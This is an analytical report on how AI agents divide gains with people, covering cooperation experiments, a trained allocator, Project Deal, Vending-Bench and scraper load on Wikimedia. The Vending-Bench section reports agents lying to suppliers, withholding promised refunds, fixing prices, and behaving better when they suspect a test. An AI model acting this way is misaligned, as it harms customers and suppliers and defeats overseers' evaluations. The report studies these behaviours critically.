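All three types of agents often agreed to cooperate. The cooperative agents always kept their promises, the fair ones occasionally broke them, and the selfish ones frequently did. People cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises. In the earlier version, Wang and colleagues relate this to strong reciprocity, a willingness to cooperate combined with a readiness to stop when others don't cooperate. Human readers of the fair agents' reasoning found that these agents broke promises mainly to avoid risk or an unequal outcome.

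This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The three types of agent also wrote different messages, and people rated those of the cooperative agents as clearer and more courteous. Something else about the fair agents could therefore have won people over. A stronger test would keep the same agent and messages and vary only how often the agent breaks its word.

Participants' ratings of the agents were a poor predictor of how they treated them. Participants rated both fair and cooperative agents as fairer and more trustworthy than human partners, yet cooperated less with the cooperative agents than with people. A company that judged its agent by such ratings might release one that is well liked but that many people exploit, harming the agent's principal.

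### An allocator with no share of its own

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities trained an agent to divide a pool among four people. The agents described so far were players themselves. Each game starts with a pool of 200 units, which is also the most it can hold. In every round, the agent gives each player some units from the pool, or none. Players decide how much to return and keep the rest as income. Returned units grow by 40% as they re-enter the pool.

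If the allocator hands out the whole pool equally, each player gets 50 units. To refill the pool, each must return about 36 and keep 14. A player who keeps all 50 earns 36 more that round, but the pool falls to 150. The players couldn't talk or punish one another, so any pressure to return units had to come from the allocator.

The researchers compared the program with simple rules. The equal rule gives everyone the same amount. The proportional rule divides the pool according to what each player returned in the last round, and the mixed rule takes the average of the two. Suppose the players return 40, 40, 20 and 0 units. These 100 units grow to 140, and the next allocation is:

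| Units returned | Equal rule | Proportional rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | 56 | 45.5 |
| 40 | 35 | 56 | 45.5 |
| 20 | 35 | 28 | 31.5 |
| 0 | 35 | 0 | 17.5 |

The equal rule rewards the player who returned nothing, while the proportional rule permanently excludes that player, because someone who receives nothing has nothing to return.

To train the allocator, the researchers recorded several hundred human games and built neural networks that imitated the players. The allocator then practised on these imitations by reinforcement learning, with the players' total income as its reward. Finally, 640 new people played in groups of four, with 40 groups for each method:

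| Method | Pool lasted 40 rounds (% of groups) | Pool lasted and all four players were still active (% of groups) | Gini coefficient of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 | 5 | About 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30 | 30 | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60 | 0 | Just under 0.4 |
| Trained allocator | 65 | About 36 | Just over 0.2 |

The 36% follows from the statement by Koster and colleagues that all four players were active in 55% of the surviving games. (If they meant 55% of all games, the allocator did even better.)

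The pool lasted about as long under the trained allocator as under the proportional rule, but more people continued to benefit from it, and their total income was about 150% higher. The equal and mixed rules produced low Gini coefficients mainly because everyone's income was low.

The preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) also reports that the allocator learned to divide the pool more equally when there was plenty and to favour some players when the pool was low. The allocator typically cut off a player who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made that player a generous offer, so players could recover from the penalty.

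The researchers then wrote a simple formula that behaves similarly. It gives the equal rule a weight of (pool/200)²² and the proportional rule the rest. The division is fully equal when the pool is full, but the equal rule's weight falls to about a third with 190 units in the pool and about a tenth with 180. In a new experiment, this formula earned players about as much as the trained allocator did and divided the income more equally. A retrained allocator later earned them more but divided the income less equally.

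Players judged the formula fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play with it again. Its appeal may have come partly from the instructions, since the researchers could explain a formula's behavior in advance more easily than a neural network's.

None of these allocators kept any of the resource for itself. The trained one was rewarded for raising people's income, so it had no incentive to withhold units from them, though it could still make mistakes such as cutting off the wrong player. An agent that drew its own reward from the pool would also benefit when people refilled it, but it would gain by leaving them only just enough to keep them doing so. Its skill at predicting how people respond to offers could help it find that minimum. These results don't show that a trained agent would leave people a fair share if it took a share itself. Researchers could test this by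 giving the allocator a commission from the pool and comparing people's income with and without the commission.

The imitation players closely predicted the new groups' results, whereas the simulated customers that Zhou and colleagues tested were too cooperative. This difference may arise because Koster and colleagues trained their imitations on people playing the same game. Such imitations can help refine a test that people have already taken, but they can't replace the first human experiment.

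### What changes when the people are real

Simulated drivers with fixed habits would have produced the wrong result in the two-road game. If the five people had kept choosing at random, as people in the all-human rooms roughly did, while all 15 agents stayed on one road, the people's journeys would have averaged 62 minutes, the same as without any agents. The real people noticed the emptier road and moved to it, so their journeys averaged 43.5 minutes.

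People can also make a generous agent worse off. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of more than 90 experiments, which found that people tend to behave more selfishly when computer players are present and can often exploit them. In the paper's own experiment, three people and three simple programs had to raise 120 units together over ten rounds, or face a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept. Earlier participants had designed the programs, which were copied from groups that had reached the target. People still assumed that the programs would contribute less than humans. People may therefore fail to recognize when an agent takes only its fair share, and could contribute less themselves if they expect it to take too much.

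In the Osaka bargaining experiment, some people resented an agent getting the larger share enough to give up money to prevent it, even though the agent's points were worthless. People in the road game and the common fund couldn't act against a particular agent, so those experiments can't show how much unfairness people would tolerate before retaliating.

The stakes were small in all these experiments. Drivers in the two-road game earned £4.50 plus a bonus of up to £2 for short journeys, so cutting the average from 60 minutes to 44 was worth 40 pence. In the common fund, a bot that gave nothing instead of everything would have cost each person about 25 pence over the game. Few people would complain about such small amounts, but a commuter who lost 20 minutes every morning might switch off the agent, and someone who depended on a fishery for food could not dismiss a poor catch as part of a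 game.

Short sessions also leave out most of the ways people deal with an unfair arrangement. The common-fund experiment took 17 minutes on average, and the allocator experiments took 15 to 35. That is too little time to organise a protest, vote for a limit or buy a better agent, and it may also be too little to learn how an agent behaves. When Koster and colleagues had 80 groups play three games in a row, income rose from the first game to the third with the retrained allocator and fell with the proportional rule, so a single game would have understated the difference between them.

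## Markets and simulated businesses

In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let AI agents buy and sell some of their belongings for them. Nobody could intervene once the bargaining had started. The employees then brought in the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, and exchanged them at the prices their agents had agreed. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the experiment also compared people who had a stronger agent with people who had a weaker one, which the employees were unaware of at the time.

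### Four copies of one market

Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers went into the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. The employee later received that amount as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the office's messaging system.

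Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time, with the same people and belongings. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People exchanged goods at the prices from only one market, an all-Opus one, and they learned which it was only after answering a survey.

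Random assignment makes this much better evidence than comparing customers who pay for a good agent with customers who don't, since the two groups would differ in other ways. A person who had Opus in one market and Haiku in another had the same bike to sell, the same tastes and the same instructions in both.

In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Each deal involved two people, so the average participant took part in about 5.4 deals.

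### What a weaker agent cost

The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
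| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

These amounts are not trivial, since the median item cost $12. Someone who made 5.4 deals and did about $2.50 worse in each would lose around $14, plus whatever they would have gained from the two deals that never happened.

A second method gave a similar result. On 44 items where Opus was the seller's agent in one mixed market and Haiku was in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35 after a buyer negotiated the price down.

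The largest gap Anthropic reports is less reliable. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. That is more than twice the effect of the buyer's model in the table, which compares prices for the same item. Much of the difference may therefore arise because Haiku buyers bought different items.

A higher price for the seller does not necessarily divide the gains from a sale more fairly. In one pair of deals, the same person sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Suppose the seller would have accepted as little as $30 and the buyer would have paid as much as $70, so that a sale at either price creates a surplus of $40. The seller gets $8 of it at $38 and $35 at $65, while an equal split would need a price of $50. On these assumptions, both divisions were unfair, because the buyer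 got most of the surplus with Haiku and the seller got most of it with Opus, the stronger agent. Researchers could calculate these shares for the real deals because Anthropic's interviews covered the prices people would accept and pay, though people may not know their limits well after a ten-minute chat.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not make up for using a weaker model. Sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the effect was no longer clear, and buyers who wanted aggressive bargaining paid no less than others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between models because people chose their own instructions.

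The agents' partners were not random either, so Opus may have got more money by finding keener buyers rather than by bargaining better. This hardly matters to the bike's owner, who gets the extra money either way, but it matters for predicting what would happen in a market where everyone faces the same few buyers.

The experiment compared people represented by a weaker agent with people represented by a stronger one. Anthropic did not compare the agents with people haggling for themselves, or with having no market at all. An employee represented by Haiku may still have been better off selling the bike than keeping it. The experiment therefore measures how agents of different strength divide gains among their principals, but does not show whether anyone lost by using an agent.

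### Whether people noticed

In the survey, participants saw their results from all four markets and rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7. A 4 meant the deal was fair, and a score at either end meant one side had been treated unfairly. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Participants were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model got less and did not seem to notice.

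The prices support the first half of that conclusion better than the survey supports the second. On a two-sided scale, the average would be close to 4 if every deal looked fair, but also if half the deals looked unfair to one side and half to the other. If the two ends of the scale stand for the seller and the buyer, Haiku's bad sales and bad purchases would pull its average in opposite directions. Asking a one-sided question, such as "How unfair was this deal to you?", would avoid the problem, as would reporting how far ratings fell from 4 in either direction.

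The satisfaction question doesn't have this flaw, but only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey, too few to rule out an advantage for Opus of as much as 0.7 points. Participants also ranked the four bundles of things their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 the Haiku bundle. Even if 70% of people truly preferred what Opus got them, a group of 28 would produce a statistically significant majority only about half the time.

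Someone could reasonably rank the Haiku bundle higher, because the bundles contained different things. A person who wanted a particular painting might prefer it to a few extra dollars.

Still, people probably couldn't reliably spot a loss of $2.50 on a second-hand item. A broken bike has no obvious correct price, so both $38 and $65 seem believable. To judge how well an agent did, its principal would have to know what another agent could have got from the same buyer, which nobody learns outside an experiment. People in the common-fund experiment may also have missed that their bot gave nothing.

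A record of prices is therefore better than a satisfaction survey for measuring who gained, but a survey can show whether people wanted what their agents bought. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The price may have been excellent, but only the principal could say whether he wanted a second snowboard. To learn whether people would object to the price gap between agents, researchers could show them the price that the other model got for the same item and then ask about fairness again.

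The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and one asked his agent to be nice and avoid haggling because he was trading with colleagues. A stronger agent might exploit its advantage more in trades between strangers or businesses. The gap might shrink for standard goods with posted prices, because there would be less to bargain over. Anthropic calls the project a pilot, and the dollar amounts are best read as evidence that a gap can exist.

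### The advantage of answering first

Project Deal compared agents by price, but a buyer's agent can also serve the buyer badly by choosing the wrong seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market from Microsoft Research in which some agents shop for consumers and others sell for businesses. Its main measure is consumer welfare, which is what a purchase is worth to the consumer minus the price, added up over all consumers. An agent that buys the wrong thing therefore scores badly even if the price is low.

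The shopping agents favoured whichever business answered first, and a fast response gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as better quality did. Consumers lose when the first offer isn't the best, and slower businesses lose customers they would have served well. Consumer welfare measures only the consumers' loss. It also rises whenever a price falls, even if the seller is a person who barely breaks even, so a study of fairness would need to record the sellers' gains too.

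### A simulated year with a vending machine

Most businesses that use agents will deal with many customers who have none. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, simulates this in a benchmark where a model runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a year. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* sets out the rules:

- The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. The run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.
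- It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders from them by email and moves the delivered goods from storage to the machine.
- Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.
- Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices, deliver something other than what they promised, or go out of business.
- Customers may write in at any time to ask for a refund.

The agent works for an invented company, Vendings and Stuff, which is its principal. The instructions make profit the agent's primary goal and state that the company will judge it "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. The program generates the sales, the suppliers' replies and the complaints, so no person buys anything.

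In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another, but each is scored on its own balance. In the games from the summer of 2026, the agents wrote under human names. They knew their rivals were AI models, but not which model used which name.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the benchmark as a test of whether an agent can run a business reliably over a long period, with scores averaged over five runs. The score does not include fairness. The evidence about fairness comes from Andon Labs reading the agents' emails, notes and reasoning.

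### Refunds, false quotes and price agreements in 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, which appeared early in the year, earned an average of about $8,018, and several later models followed a similar pattern. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, it promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters." Claude World reports that the model's review of the year listed refund avoidance as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars. The model also falsely told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got a 40% price cut. In the Arena, it organised a price-fixing agreement and raised its Kit Kat price by 75% when a rival ran out. Andon Labs, quoted in Inc., said the model took "concerning actions more often than prior models."

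The table follows the main models since then. Balances are averages for an agent running its machine alone.

| Model | Average final balance | False claims to suppliers | Price agreements with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Organised one |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Took part |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | None seen | Declined every invitation |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | None found | Took part, but less often |
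| Claude Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Yes | Proposed them |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | None seen | Proposed one and undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Proposed or joined them in all six games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | Rejected the idea about 30 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | None |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | None |

Newer models did not get steadily better or worse. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the deception seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, though it still joined agreements and in one case raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It also ran its business much worse, sending about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and paying honest ones roughly twice as much.

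Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the earlier conduct. Fable 5 claimed to have a lower quote from a competing distributor, and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing agreements in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to fix prices, a gap this large would still occur about one time in ten.

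The next Arena games matched Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 also noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the American law against it, but later proposed similar arrangements. It paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds across six games, each lasting a simulated year.

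Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) found no price agreements among the three models, but all three lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 still refused refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. The larger GPT-6 Astra never lied in its own runs and earned $15,515, the most of any model up to then.

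Models often misremember prices, so in the September post Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 lied by this definition when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices.

Fable 5.2, the newest Claude model in the series, came twelfth. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings, says the model suspected it was being tested. It took customers' complaints for exam questions and a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

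### From counts of misconduct to shares of money

A list of lies and agreements does not show how much money moved from one party to another. Opus 5's refunds are a good example. If customers had valid claims to $10 over the six games, $8.54 would be fairly generous, and if they had valid claims to $400, it would be about 2%. A usable measure needs both numbers:

refund rate = refunds paid on valid claims / refunds owed on valid claims

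Vending-Bench could supply the denominator for the refund rate on valid claims, because the program that generates the complaints could record whether each product was faulty. A second rate should cover invalid claims, since an agent that pays everyone who complains gives away its principal's money. An agent that refuses everyone would score 0% on valid claims but handle every invalid one correctly, while a fair agent would do well on both. Promised refunds that never arrive need a separate count, because a customer who has been promised one may stop asking.

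For prices, the natural measure is the amount above what customers would have paid if the sellers had competed:

overcharge = (price charged − competitive price) × units sold

According to Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, the agents in the summer games all bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others not to sell below $2.15. Suppose competition would have brought the price to $1.70, and that customers would have bought 100 bottles at that price but only 80 at $2.15. Under the agreement, customers would pay an extra 80 × $0.45 = $36 for the bottles they still bought, and would go without the 20 others they would have bought at $1.70.

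If sales fall steadily as the price rises, one can also calculate how the two sides divide the surplus:

| | At $1.70 | At $2.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' gain | $112.50 | $72 |
| Sellers' gain | $20 | $52 |
| Total | $132.50 | $124 |
| Customers' share | 85% | 58% |

The agreement makes the sellers $32 better off and the customers $40.50 worse off, a net loss of $8.50. Real shops rarely know how many customers would have bought at a different price, but researchers can look this up in a simulation. Each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a number for how strongly sales respond to price, according to Fable 5.2's recall of a paper on the benchmark.

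The competitive price is harder to determine. One estimate is the price just before the agreement. If Opus 4.8's drinks were competitively priced before it raised them by 34%, about a quarter of what customers paid afterwards was overcharge. But agents sometimes reach an agreement because a price war has pushed prices unusually low, and this estimate would then exaggerate the harm. Running the same models in the same location without email would give a better baseline. Agents might still learn to follow one another's prices without communicating, so a further run with simple programs that set prices independently would be a useful check.

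With a measure like this, some of the conduct in the Arena looks different. GPT-5.6 Sol immediately broke its own agreement by charging $2.14. Customers in the Arena nearly always choose the cheapest machine, so Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it then matched the price. Sol betrayed Opus 5, but customers saved one cent a bottle. If the 11 truces Opus 5 broke led to real price cuts, breaking them may have helped customers more than keeping them would have. The Kit Kat buyers, by contrast, paid 75% more without any agreement. Counting agreements would miss that overcharge, though part of the increase might be a reasonable response to a shortage.

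Studies should also estimate how much an agent gains from false claims to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. The lie saved Opus 5.5 up to 35 cents a can, or less if the new supplier would have charged under $1.35 anyway. Some of the simulated suppliers try to cheat the agent, so a lie might occasionally move an inflated price towards a fair one. Studies should still report dishonesty separately from unfair division, because it matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the agent. The loss is easier to measure for the goods GPT-6 Sol didn't pay for, because the supplier lost exactly what they were worth.

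### Ruthless instructions and imaginary customers

One objection is that Andon Labs got what it asked for. The prompt makes the final balance the only standard, some versions include an instruction to do whatever it takes, and no real customers go without refunds. People bluff in poker and lie in the board game Diplomacy without being dishonest in the rest of their lives. In the summer games, agents could report problems to a "management" address. The reply was always that the company might or might not act, and it never did, so an agent could reasonably conclude that its employer didn't care.

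The prompt does not explain everything, though, because models with the same prompt behave differently. The best comparison comes from the five Arena games in which Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played one another with the same instructions, market and simulated customers. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did.

Profit did not require misconduct either. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) summarises a post by OpenAI's Sam Altman, which said that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. GPT-6 Astra earned more than every model that lied. Both GPT models made money legitimately, for example by using better suppliers and stocking more steadily, so a company can't excuse an agent's lies by pointing to its sales target.

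Comparisons between different sets of games are less reliable. Opus 5 took part in price agreements in all its games and Opus 5.5 in none, but Opus 5 faced a rival that proposed a price floor, while neither of Opus 5.5's rivals colluded. Opus 5.5's refusals, of which there were about thirty, are better evidence of a real change than its lack of agreements. Each Arena result is also based on only four to six games.

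Models with identical prompts may also differ in what they believe about their situation. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway." Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude to avoid a penalty in the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons for its refusals. A model that behaves well because it expects punishment might behave worse where nobody is checking.

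*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment on a different kind of task. With one added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2 took illegitimate shortcuts in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If the same holds in the vending simulation, a model that suspects it is being tested could treat simulated customers well and real ones badly.

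The differences between models show that the prompt leaves room for choice, but not which models would refund a real person's money. Researchers could learn more by changing one element at a time. For example, they could tell the agent to earn a profit while treating customers fairly and see whether the refund rate rises, or they could remove profit from the score. If an agent still refused valid claims, it would be hard to argue that it was merely following instructions.

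Andon Labs has also had agents sell to real customers. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines in company offices, where agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. A refund rate from such machines would involve customers' real money, but office workers who enjoy testing an AI shopkeeper may not complain the way ordinary shoppers do.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* goes further by letting agents start their own businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first round, in which Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 of starting capital apiece. All 15 lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, and one of the other businesses, Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177. With so few customers, there was almost no surplus to divide.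 The rules also required easy refunds, which protects the public but makes the refund records less informative than those from the simulation, where agents could choose whether to give refunds.

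## Traffic records from web servers shared by people and automated programs

The businesses that agents ran had almost no real customers, but millions of people use public websites alongside automated programs every day. These sites' servers log the requests they receive, so the logs show real demand on a shared resource. Most of the programs in the logs are crawlers, which follow links and copy pages, rather than agents.

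Each request uses some of the server's bandwidth (the capacity of its internet connection) and some computing time. An extra request doesn't affect other visitors when the server has spare capacity, but if requests arrive faster than the server can answer them, people wait longer or get an error message. Copying a million pages on a quiet night may therefore harm nobody, while copying far fewer at a busy time may prevent people from using the site.

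### Page views and costly requests

The best-known figures come from the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reported that automated programs made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive requests.

The gap comes from how the Foundation stores pages. It keeps copies of recently requested articles in data centres around the world. If someone requests a popular article, the nearest centre usually has a copy and returns it. If nobody nearby has requested the article lately, the request goes to a core data centre, which sends the page back. People mostly read the same popular pages, while crawlers work through everything, so crawlers' requests reach the core centres more often.

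If both percentages covered the same requests, a bot's page view would be about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be resource-intensive. The true ratio may differ, because slides from the Wikimedia Foundation indicate that the 65% covers every way of reaching its content, not only page views. People also cause resource-intensive requests. When the Catholic Church announced Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, readers rushed to an article that editors kept changing, and each edit made the stored copies out of date.

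The computing resources used by requests are a better measure than page views of how much capacity bots take up, but they still don't show what readers lost. Mueller and colleagues describe how readers were affected when former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024. Many people watched a 90-minute video of Carter's 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, doubling the normal network traffic. Some of the Foundation's connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Bots had already used up part of the network's spare capacity. Bandwidth used for images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because programs were copying files from Wikimedia Commons, the Foundation's media library.

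heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* attributes the slowdown to these programs, but the cause is less clear than that. Suppose the connections could carry 100 units of traffic, and that on a normal day people used 40 and bots used 20. If the video added 60, demand would reach 120. Without the bots it would have been 100, which just fits, and without the video it would have been 60. Removing either one would have prevented the slowdown, so knowing how much each used does not settle which was to blame.

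The bots' operators may also have lacked a more efficient way to get the files. A Wikipedia editor who replied to the post pointed out that the Foundation offered bulk downloads of its text but had offered none of Commons media for over a decade. Mueller answered that bots also scrape material that is available in bulk. The operators could therefore have avoided some of the load, and the Foundation could perhaps have prevented some by offering bulk downloads of media.

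### Newer figures and disguised bots

The newest figures show a similar share of page views. In *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) put bots at about 35% of Wikipedia's traffic. Bots that identify themselves made 18.4% of views in March 2026. For the most resource-intensive requests, they still cite the 2025 figure of 65%. The Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 mentions "unprecedented increases in bot traffic" but doesn't update that figure either.

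Human page views fell by an average of 11.7% in the first five months of 2026. A fall like this can raise bots' share of requests even if they make no more of them. For example, if bots made 35% of requests and human requests then fell by 11.7%, the bots' share would rise to 38%. Tarkowski and Valdelli quote a Foundation manager who attributes the decline to social media and to AI and search engines that answer questions directly, often from Wikipedia's own content, so the fall is poor evidence that bots crowded readers out.

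Even the human count is uncertain, because some bots imitate people. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation re-evaluated its figures for March to August 2025 and found that a surge of apparently human visits in May and June had come largely from disguised bots. An essay in The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, argues that detection always misses a significant share of bots, so the human audience is probably smaller than the charts show.

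### Four days of failed queries

An outage in May 2026 shows more directly how people can lose access to a shared service. Researchers, librarians and developers use a public query service to search Wikidata, the Foundation's free database of facts. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that the outage lasted nearly 95 hours and that half of all outside requests timed out at the peak.

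The engineers' own record, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), explains how the damage spread:

1. Aggressive scrapers (programs that extract data from websites) overloaded the database, and many users' queries timed out.
2. The overloaded database began limiting requests, including those from the Foundation's own program for adding new facts. Six servers ended up giving answers based on data more than 20 hours old.
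3. The delay in updates triggered another safeguard, which slowed requests to Wikidata itself.

On the Friday, engineers limited the heaviest users they could find, but the outage continued over the weekend. They had looked for those users in a sample of one in every 128 requests across all Wikimedia sites. A program that sends a modest number of demanding queries is easy to miss in such a sample, since 1,000 queries would appear only about eight times. On the Monday, they searched the query service's full logs and found another scraper. After they restricted it, the rate of timeouts returned to normal.

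That recovery is good evidence that the scraper contributed to the outage, but weaker evidence that it would have caused one alone, because the earlier limits were also reducing the load. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) records a previous overload of the service in which engineers found no clearly abusive traffic with their usual tools.

In October 2026, the Foundation reported heavy traffic from AI agents on its sites. According to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), it attributed millions of automated requests, millions of crawled pages and hundreds of thousands of Wikidata queries to agents operated by OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation's conclusion that this traffic "may have contributed" to the outage. The incident report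 does not name OpenAI, and the Foundation has not said whether OpenAI's agents were the scraper that engineers found on the Monday.

A total in the hundreds of thousands is not enough to determine how much load agents put on the server. For example, 300,000 queries would average nearly one per second if agents sent them all during the outage, but one every nine seconds if they spread them over a month. The load also depends on the type of query, since searching the whole database takes far more work than looking up a single date.

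### Losses from the countermeasures

People also lose access when a host limits or blocks scrapers. Novaknown reports that the limits imposed in May affected legitimate users before engineers lifted them. In January, after scrapers had taken the query service down completely, an emergency block shut out someone whose program made only two requests an hour. Such mistakes are hard to avoid because, according to MediaWiki, the website for Wikipedia's software, scrapers increasingly route their requests through home internet connections, so measures against them can also affect ordinary users.

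The Foundation was already planning wider limits before the May outage. In March, *New global API rate limits* (Tweed, 2026) announced that the Foundation would introduce rate limits across its APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026) lists the goals of halving the time engineers spend fighting scrapers and keeping capacity in reserve so that people can view popular media. Donors pay for the engineers and servers, and *Mining the commons* objects that AI companies receive much of the benefit.

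Smaller sites may have less capacity to spare. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) reports 214 page loads by bots for every one by a person on a database of charitable donors with 1.5 million pages. Amazon's AI search crawler alone read 117,000 pages a day, enough to cover the whole site in 13 days, and had never sent it a visitor. The site's owner blocked that crawler and added a CAPTCHA, a test meant to let people in and keep programs out. Visitors solved it only 0.24% of the time. Most of the failures were probably bots, but any person who gave up and closed the page would be counted as a failure too.

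Sites for programmers have made similar complaints. LWN, a Linux news site mentioned by heise online, found that crawlers slowed the site for everyone. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia* (2025) describes the crawlers' effect on open-source hosts such as SourceHut.

### Crawlers and agents in the same log

A crawler that collects training data copies pages in case they are useful later, while an agent may fetch a page to answer a question someone has just asked. If the agent reads only the article that person would have read, it adds little to the server's load. Reading 30 articles for the same question adds much more, but may also give the person a better answer.

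Wikimedia's figures separate bots that identify themselves from those that don't, but they don't separate training crawlers from agents. HUMAN Security, a security company, does so for the traffic it monitors. Fortune (2026) reports the company's finding that training crawlers made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, a shrinking share. If the company's categories don't overlap, agents produced less than a third of that traffic. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, to about 80 times its earlier level, while scraper traffic grew by 597%. Without the starting number, the growth rate doesn't show how much capacity agents use.

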